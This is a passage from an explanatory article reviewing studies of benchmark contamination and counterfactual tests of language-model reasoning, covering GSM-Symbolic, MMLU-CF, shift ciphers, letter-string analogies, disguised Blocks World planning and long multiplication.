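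The paper's main text gives the rank correlation between this measure and the loss as 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link stronger. So memorization probably explains part of the losses.

Several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in score on the new questions but assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, which may have exposed it to GSM8K's lines of reasoning but not its questions. The Llemma models assigned GSM8K a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data, but the models' scores barely dropped. Developers can also inflate a score without any leak, for example by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or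 by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

### New names and numbers

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. One original question describes 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls bring the total to 62 toys. The answer is 14. A new version might have 74 blocks, 38 animals, 52 rings and 290 toys in all, which leaves 126 balls. The steps are the same, as in the renumbered bakery problem.

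The researchers tested 25 models, though not the original GPT-4. They also made a version of the problems with an added clause that doesn't change the correct answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
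| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Most scores fell when the names and numbers changed, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not "capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

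Desi Ivanova and two co-authors challenged this on statistical grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, its score on $N$ questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$ correct answers. On 100 questions, that is between 3 and 4 points for Phi-3.5-mini, so chance could account for its fall of 5.9 points. For GPT-4o, the formula predicts a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between sets, slightly more than the 1.9 that the Apple team observed and found noteworthy.

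By this standard, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look like mistakes in the published table. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, despite very different scores on the original questions. Still, taken together, the models showed a weak tendency to do worse on the new versions.

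Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. But they replied that a model which understands a question should answer every version of it correctly, so they regard variation as evidence in itself. However, a model can be inconsistent whether or not it has seen the original questions, so the critics' approach is better for estimating how much scores are inflated.

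The new versions also contain larger numbers. The toy template allows only totals above 100, so it cannot generate the original question, which has 62 toys. Ivanova and her co-authors estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. If other templates have the same flaw, arithmetic errors could explain much of Phi-3.5-mini's drop in score. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated difference was less than one percentage point.

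Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a better statistical method. They fitted a regression that in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_t + b\,V + c\,\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n,$$

where $a_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $\gamma$ adds up the logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. For the toy problem, $\gamma$ is 5.1 in the original and 7.6 in the version with 290 toys.

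Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when the regression left out $\gamma$, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Including $\gamma$ removed the effect in four of the eight. Phi-2 no longer showed a significant fall when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns. So some small models seem to depend on familiar problems, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

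### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The critics of the study's statistics agreed that every model did significantly worse when the problems had an extra clause. GPT-4o's score fell by almost 32 points, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, dropped 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models turned phrases into operations because similar phrases had called for those operations in training. Some models still failed after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

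Some of the mistakes were obvious. Another problem gave current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. Asked what the buyer should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Other problems were less clearly worded. One asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might reasonably wonder why the donation is mentioned.

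*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested how much this ambiguity matters. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117. For example, it kept a clause about a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity in the question, but rejected one saying that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total.

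On the unfiltered questions, the drop was close to the one Apple had found. On the filtered ones, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. GPT-4o was the current version when the Apple paper came out, so model improvements can't explain why its drop disappeared.

However, the filter may have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 kept the clauses it recognized as irrelevant, and other strong models probably recognize the same ones. A second model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drop on its selection was also indistinguishable from zero. With so few questions, the test could also miss a drop of a few points. Neither study gave its problems to people, which would be the best way to find out how misleading the clauses are. Subtracting the small kiwis still looks like a genuine mistake, but the size of Apple's drop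 is poor evidence that the models couldn't reason.

### A replacement for MMLU

It is harder to write new questions like MMLU's than new school problems, because MMLU covers such a range of subjects. For *MMLU-CF*, a Microsoft Research study, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 web domains and narrowed them down to 20,000. They published half and kept the other half private as the test set. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the private half, compared with 88.0% on MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.4%, compared with 86.5%.

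The researchers deliberately made the new benchmark harder than MMLU, so even a model that had never seen MMLU should score lower on it. It would therefore be wrong to read the gap of about 15 points as inflation. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of questions from 0 to 9. It rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below 4, while the researchers centred their own selection on 6. They also reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". In roughly one question in eight, that option would replace the correct answer, and a model would then have to reject the other three.

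The other results suggest that difficulty explains much of the gap. All the proprietary models and the large open ones lost 13 to 19 points, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 13. Exposure could explain such similar losses only if it had helped all these models about equally.

GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both halves, as expected if it had seen neither. If a later model does much better on the published half than on the unpublished half, it has probably trained on the published questions.

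### Using other models to correct for difficulty

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) test a group of reference models on both the old benchmark and the new one to distinguish inflated scores from harder questions. If the new questions are harder, the reference models will lose points too. A model's old score is inflated if it is higher than expected from its score on the new benchmark.

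In symbols, let $S_D$ be a model's score on the old benchmark and $S_R$ its score on the new one. The estimated inflation is

$$\delta = S_D - H(S_R), \qquad H = F_D^{-1} \circ F_R.$$

$F_R$ converts a score on the new benchmark into a percentile among the reference models, and $F_D^{-1}$ converts that percentile into a score on the old benchmark. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark. Reference models at the same percentile score 37% on the old benchmark, but this model scores 72%, so its old score is inflated by 35 percentage points.

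The choice of new questions determines which kind of inflation the method measures:

| New questions | What a positive $\delta$ suggests |
|---|---|
| Old questions in other words | The model depends on the exact wording |
| Freshly generated questions of the same type | The model copes with rewording but depends on those particular questions |
| A different benchmark for the same skill | The model has learned this benchmark's type of question but not the wider skill |

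The last case corresponds to shallow generalization. It is the least serious but also the hardest to interpret, because two benchmarks for the same skill never measure quite the same thing.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It detected 89% of cases where the inflated score depended on the questions' wording and 98% of cases where it depended on the particular questions, compared with 85% and 71% for the best older method. Among public models, it found inflated scores for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi-34B. The method can miss inflation that all models share, because contaminated reference models raise the score it predicts for other models.

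We can do a crude version of the same calculation for GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU. It scored 70.4% on MMLU-CF, between two Qwen2.5 models that scored 69.7% and 71.6%. Those models scored 83.9% and 85.3% on MMLU, and interpolating between them gives an expected score of about 84.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. It scored 86.5%. On this estimate, exposure raised its score by about 2 points more than it raised the Qwen models' scores, although all three MMLU scores may be inflated.

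### The same questions in other words

Rewording the old questions avoids the need to match their topics, but the new wording can introduce other problems. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026), Reddy and Karmakar tested six models on about 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a second version that described key people or things instead of naming them.

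| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |

The average fell by 5.1 points on the paraphrases and 7.0 on the indirect versions. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the drops to reliance on familiar wording. But the reader of an indirect description also has to work out what it refers to, so some loss on those versions would be normal even for people.

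These scores may be unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or marked its answers. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the original questions, far below the 88.0% that Zhao and colleagues reported for it on MMLU as a whole, and harder subjects seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The average for the original questions is 61.5% in the results by model but 66.0% in the results by subject. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with 60 correct answers out of 102 original questions and 65 out of 96 paraphrases, so the two sets may not cover the same questions.

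With so few questions, GPT-4o's 9-point gain on the paraphrases could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o may also have written paraphrases that suited it, by clarifying questions or choosing words it handles well. Either way, the audit gives no sign that GPT-4o relied on MMLU's exact wording.

Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B each lost between 13 and 14 points on the paraphrases, and these drops are harder to dismiss. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 17.5 points lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU, a larger drop than for most models of its size. Both tests are imperfect, but together they suggest that its MMLU score is somewhat inflated.

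## What happens when the rules of a familiar task change?

When researchers changed one rule of a task that GPT-4 could do, its score usually fell sharply, though seldom to the level of guessing. Recent reasoning models lose much less, and one of the best lost only 6% of its planning score.

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change the method, so a model can still solve it by repeating a routine it has practised on thousands of similar problems. A counterfactual task also keeps the steps, but it changes an assumption that nearly all the practice examples shared. A model that has learned a general procedure can carry out the steps under the new rule, while one that has learned only the routine will keep following the old rule. Many of its wrong answers will then be correct answers to the familiar task.

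### One sum in two bases

The sum 48 + 35 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9. In both bases, we first add 8 and 5 to get thirteen. In base 10, thirteen is one ten and 3, so we write 3 and carry 1. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and 4, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 in both bases.

For digits $a$ and $b$, an incoming carry $c$ and a base $B$, the digit to write down and the new carry are

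$$s = (a+b+c) \bmod B, \qquad c' = \left\lfloor \frac{a+b+c}{B} \right\rfloor.$$

Only $B$ differs between the two sums, and a model that ignores the change will answer 83.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the launch version of GPT-4 on two-digit addition, with 1,000 problems in each base. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number follows a given one in base 9 (50 follows 48). It answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of the drop.

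A model that ignored the base-9 rule would still get some sums right, such as 23 + 45, which has the same answer in both bases because no column reaches 9. But an early version of Claude, which was nearly perfect in base 10, got only 0.2% of the base-9 sums right when it answered directly. The test therefore probably contained very few sums with the same answer in both bases, and GPT-4, which scored 38.6%, did add in base 9 some of the time.

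### Eleven altered tasks

Wu and colleagues created altered versions of eleven tasks. The scores below come from prompts that told GPT-4 to think step by step, except when it had to write programs. A range of scores covers several changes to the same task.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
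| Working out what a program returns | List positions start at 0 | They start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Writing programs (53 tasks where the rule matters) | List positions start at 0 | They start at 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English word order | Five other orders | 76% | 66–70% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Mostly sensible premises | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
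| Giving coordinates for three objects | Usual compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or scrambled | 98% | 9–71% |
| Drawing an object in code | Upright | Upside down or on its side | 86% | 47–52% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | C major | Other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |
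| Completing a set in the card game SET | Normal rules | One rule inverted | 100% | 61% |

Chess is the clearest case of GPT-4 relying on habit. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, give or take about 2.5 points by chance. GPT-4 scored 53.6%, which is compatible with guessing. It correctly answered every question about the new positions of the knights and bishops, but could not use that knowledge to judge whether four opening moves were legal.

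The drawing test bears on the unicorn that GPT-4 drew in the "Sparks" paper. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw 100 different objects, both upright and turned, in another graphics language, and ruled out commands such as `rotate` that would turn the drawing for it. For objects with a usual way up, people accepted 93.1% of the upright drawings but only 21.3% to 44.0% of the turned ones. For objects without one, the score fell much less, from 76.2% to between 58.0% and 69.8%. GPT-4 left a house and a penguin upright, and when it did turn the unicorn, it struggled to produce a meaningful drawing. GPT-4 could use what it had learned about a unicorn's shape far better when drawing it in the usual position.

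At least in arithmetic, GPT-4's performance seems to depend more on how common a changed rule is than on how far it departs from the usual one. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 (60.2%) and 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Among the altered compass directions, it did best when north and south were swapped, perhaps because some plotting software has a vertical axis that points down. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best with "drop D", which is popular.

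These patterns look like the effect of practice, but they don't show that GPT-4 could only repeat practised answers. Models that did well under the usual rules generally did well under the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that GPT-4 did some of both.

### Were the changed tasks harder?

A lower score is evidence that GPT-4 relies on habit only if the changed task is about as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty but acknowledged that they could not always do so. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10. Musicians often recall a note in the usual key and then transpose it, so the changed task takes two steps instead of one.

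Their experiment with worked examples is more informative than arguments about difficulty. When the prompt included 16 solved sums, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, still below its 99.9% in base 10. Either it already knew most of the method but had failed to apply it when given only an instruction, or it learned the method from the examples. Both explanations count against the view that it could only repeat base-10 sums.

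In base 8, a single solved example raised GPT-4's score from 60.2% to 97.3%, almost closing the gap. GPT-4 had also scored 82.3% in base 8 when the prompt did not tell it to think step by step. Because the score varies so much with the prompt, it is a poor measure of the best a model can do. It is a better measure of what the model does without help, which also matters because a user with an unusual problem may not have a solved example to offer.

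Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected that people would also do worse on the changed tasks under time pressure and could adapt given enough time to think and revise. There is good evidence that unfamiliar content hurts human reasoning. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the correct inference. GPT-4's fall from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic problems with absurd premises resembles this human weakness. Its collapse in chess is harder to explain this way, since a player who knows where the knights are can usually say where they can move.

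### Ciphers that GPT-4 could read only when they were common

Some tasks have many equally hard versions, only a few of which are common online. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used such tasks to separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity. Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "ecv". Decoding moves the letters back.

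A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and three of the 25 possible shifts are much more common than the others. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, writers often explain the cipher with a shift of 1, and forum users hide hints and spoilers with a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences with each shift, told GPT-4 which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

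Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 handles shifts of 1 and 3 but fails at a shift of 2. Reading text in tokens instead of letters can't explain it either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words, but only 3% from the second letters. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32% into reverse order. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which web pages mention about equally often. This shows that GPT-4 had no general trouble with sorting backwards.

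The probability of the answer mattered too. On ordinary sentences with a shift of 13, GPT-4 scored 51%, but on sentences whose words McCoy and colleagues had replaced and shuffled, it scored 13%. They explained this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer})\, P(\text{answer}).$$

Only one sentence can produce a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should be zero for every other sentence, and it should make no difference how likely the sentence is as English. But if a model has learned the cipher imprecisely, several sentences remain possible and the most natural one tends to win. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about "Annathon" and "our Copyright Users" as one about "Annabeth" and "our Prophetic Users". (McCoy and colleagues did not claim that a model actually calculates these two factors.)

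*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the same tendency to produce English words. GPT-4o was asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It described the method and decoded the second word correctly, but decoded the first as the English word "ranker".

These results are better evidence of how GPT-4 performs when it answers quickly than of the limits of what it can do. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for the answer without intermediate steps, and claimed only that rare versions are harder for language models, not impossible. Better instructions can help. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a method that generates task instructions improved decoding most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to handle a shift that runs past the end of the alphabet.

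### What reinforcement learning changed

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early test of whether training a model to reason would remove these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 common and rare versions of five tasks. GPT-4 and other earlier models had shown large gaps on at least some of these tasks, but o1 did about equally well on both versions. It correctly formed 100% of the first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of the second-letter ones.

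Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in performance between common and rare versions of a task, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted lists into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with cipher shifts of 13 and 12, but when the sentences were improbable, it did worse with 12, the rarer shift. It also used far more tokens on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

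The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. That gap is about as wide as GPT-4's, although o1's worst result was close to GPT-4's best. A person who decodes letter by letter would also find a natural sentence easier to check, so some effect of this kind is compatible with a general method. GPT-4's 2% accuracy on a shift of 2 is much harder to reconcile with a general method.

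### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Unusually, both sides of the dispute over letter-string analogies tested people. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, and most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students new problems of this kind, some with reversed, doubled or interleaved letters. GPT-3 did better than the students on average. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to find analogies, and early tests suggested that GPT-4 did even better.

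In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West disagreed that the tests could establish this, and tried problems in a made-up alphabet. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell then compared three GPT models with 136 people on problems with permuted letters and with symbols in place of letters, and the people scored significantly higher than any of the models.

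Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in a reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. Suppose the alphabet includes the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way that q a h v changes to q a h m. The solver has to notice that m comes two places after v, then replace f with the letter two places after it, which gives k w b t. Language models were known to be bad at counting positions in a list.

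Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used the programs to look up the positions of letters, and it worked out the analogies itself. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The published error counts imply that it solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%. Nearly half of its errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting them, and the share was similar for people. It did equally well with a new alphabet, so its score didn't simply come from having seen the published problems.

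However, the comparison changed two things at once. The prompt for the version without programs told GPT-4 to give only the answer, but in the version with programs GPT-4 was free to reason at length and usually did. The improvement could therefore have come partly from the written reasoning. Either explanation supports Webb and colleagues against the claim that GPT-4 could only imitate familiar analogies, but the experiment doesn't establish that counting was the obstacle.

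Later that year, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) published a larger study with 263 people, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Across ordinary and altered alphabets, people solved an average of 75.4% of the simplest problems and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones, most of all with symbols. GPT-4 could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. Many of the simplest problems require little more counting than that, so trouble with counting seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

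People did much worse on harder problems. When a problem included one further change, such as a reversed string, people scored 35.8% and GPT-4 scored 27.1%. With three further changes, the scores were 26.0% and 19.5%, and the alphabet made little difference to either. People also did substantially worse with symbols once a problem had one further change. So human reasoning was robust only on problems that people found easy.

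Lewis and Mitchell also changed Webb and colleagues' number puzzles, in which the solver fills the empty cell of a three-by-three grid.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, last cell empty | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits, last cell empty | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Digits, empty cell in a random position | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original puzzles and on the version with symbols, which is evidence that it had found the abstract pattern and did not depend on familiar digits. Its score then fell by over 30 points when the empty cell moved, even though it correctly located the gap in nine cases out of nine. A likely reason is that GPT-4 can fill an empty last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but a gap in the middle requires it to also use the text that follows. Like most of these experiments, this one asked GPT-4 for a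 short answer, and Lewis and Mitchell left chain-of-thought prompts and reasoning models to later work.

### Blocks World under other names

Mystery Blocksworld, a test from Kambhampati's group, is Blocks World with the names changed. The solver receives a list of the allowed actions, with each action's conditions and effects. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses one such renaming, in which the action `stack` becomes `act3` and the relation `on` becomes `pred7`. The description still contains everything needed to find a plan, but the solver loses the hint that the objects are blocks, and with it the use of anything it has read about stacking them.

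The disguise cut GPT-4's success rate from about 30% to a few percent at most. The reasoning model o1-preview did far better with either set of names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On a second type of problem, about moving packages, it solved 94% of the ordinary versions and 52% of the disguised ones.

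The published disguise could itself have entered the training data, so the group also made a version with random names. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems, taking nearly two minutes on each. An ordinary planning program solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. Across the disguised versions, o1-preview kept between two-fifths and just over half of its original score, while GPT-4 kept almost none of its own.

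These problems had at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight types of planning problem, including Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. In the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program.

| Solver | Blocks World: ordinary names (of 45) | Blocks World: random names (of 45) | All types: ordinary names (of 360) | All types: random names (of 360) | Share kept, all types |
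|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 | 100% |

By 2026, the best language model in the study solved more of the ordinary tasks than a prize-winning planning program, and almost as many of the disguised ones. The names still helped, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly fewer tasks when they were disguised, even though it wrote much longer chains of thought.

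Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes saw through the disguise, so it could have recalled what it already knew about those tasks. In its chain of thought, it regularly recognized four of the eight types from their structure alone, including Blocks World and the puzzle game Sokoban, but it never recognized the other four. The number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 on the types it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its score had depended on recognition, it should have fallen much more on the unrecognized types.

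This result is hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's view that language models only retrieve. He used the renaming test to distinguish planning from retrieval, and a model that passes it on new tasks, including some it can't identify, has met his standard. It would hardly help his view to say that the model retrieves a general planning method and applies it to any symbols, because that is nearly the same as saying that it can plan.

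The improvement seems to have come mainly from training models to reason, and less from newer or larger training data. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without that training, failed every disguised task, as GPT-4 probably would have. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model can follow unfamiliar rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way on problems whose rules contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. In their chains of thought, the models fell back on the rule they already knew, much as GPT-4 had when it left the penguin upright.

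## Do models fail when a problem needs more steps?

GPT-4 failed even on problems with fairly few steps. It multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell close to zero as the numbers got longer. Reasoning models can solve much longer problems, and many of their remaining failures are mistakes in carrying out a method they seem to have learned.

These tests keep the rules the same but make the problem longer. They measure compositional generalization, the ability to combine known steps into longer sequences than the ones practised. A pupil who has learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can multiply six-digit numbers without another lesson, though with more mistakes. A system that relies on stored fragments of worked examples should do well only on problems that those fragments cover.

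### How small errors add up

Errors compound over the steps of a problem, as they do over the tokens of a memorized solution. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all $n$ steps right is $p^n$. At 98% per step, the chance of getting 50 steps right is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

| Accuracy per step | 31 steps | 50 steps | 127 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps |
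|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 53% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 99% | 73% | 61% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 95% | 88% | 77% | 36% |

A steep fall therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the procedure. The model in the top row knows every step and still fails almost every long problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the length at which success drops to one half:

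$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors at each step are independent, a model has about a 50% chance of completing 34 steps without a mistake at 98% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Accuracy gains that look trivial on short problems can therefore multiply the number of steps a model can handle.

The formula also predicts how fast accuracy should fall, so it can't explain every failure. If a model is nearly perfect on short problems and its accuracy collapses on slightly longer ones, a small constant error rate can't be the only cause.

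### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) represents long multiplication as a graph in which each point is a number and each arrow runs from a number to a result calculated from it. For 7 × 49, the starting points are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so we write 3 and carry 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the 6 gives 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. Larger numbers make the graph deeper, with longer chains of dependent steps, and wider, with more partial results to track.

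GPT-4 scored 59% on three-digit numbers, barely better than ChatGPT's 55%. Accuracy also fell towards zero on larger logic puzzles and on a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication seems to fall too steeply for a constant error rate per step. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit multiplications. If these caused all the errors, GPT-4 would get each one right about 94% of the time, and would get all 25 needed for five-digit numbers right 23% of the time. But GPT-4 was given no worked example in this test and may not have gone through the steps at all. The blog post *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (Bob, 2023) describes teaching it the written method as one might teach a person. The prompt worked for three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones.

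To test whether training on the task would help, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on solutions with every intermediate step written out led to the same result. They also continued training far past the point where accuracy had levelled off, which sometimes produces a sudden improvement on new problems, but saw no such improvement in a run that cost $50,000.

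Dziri and colleagues then counted how often the partial calculations behind each test answer appeared in the fine-tuning data with the same numbers. Those behind correct answers appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of training examples without learning a general method.

This evidence is only a correlation, and it concerns models whose fine-tuning data the researchers had, so it can't show where GPT-4's correct answers came from. Another of their findings is harder to dismiss. When a model wrote out its steps for four-digit by two-digit problems, a size not included in its fine-tuning data, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed at least one mistake in the working. Those answers can't have come from the written steps alone.

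The failed fine-tuning is good evidence that this GPT-3 had learned a routine tied to particular problem sizes, but it doesn't show that the limit is permanent. Çelebi (2025), in *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training*, reports a later study in which models with ordinary training got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right because they failed to store and retrieve intermediate results. The researchers found training methods that overcame the problem.

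### Apple's puzzles

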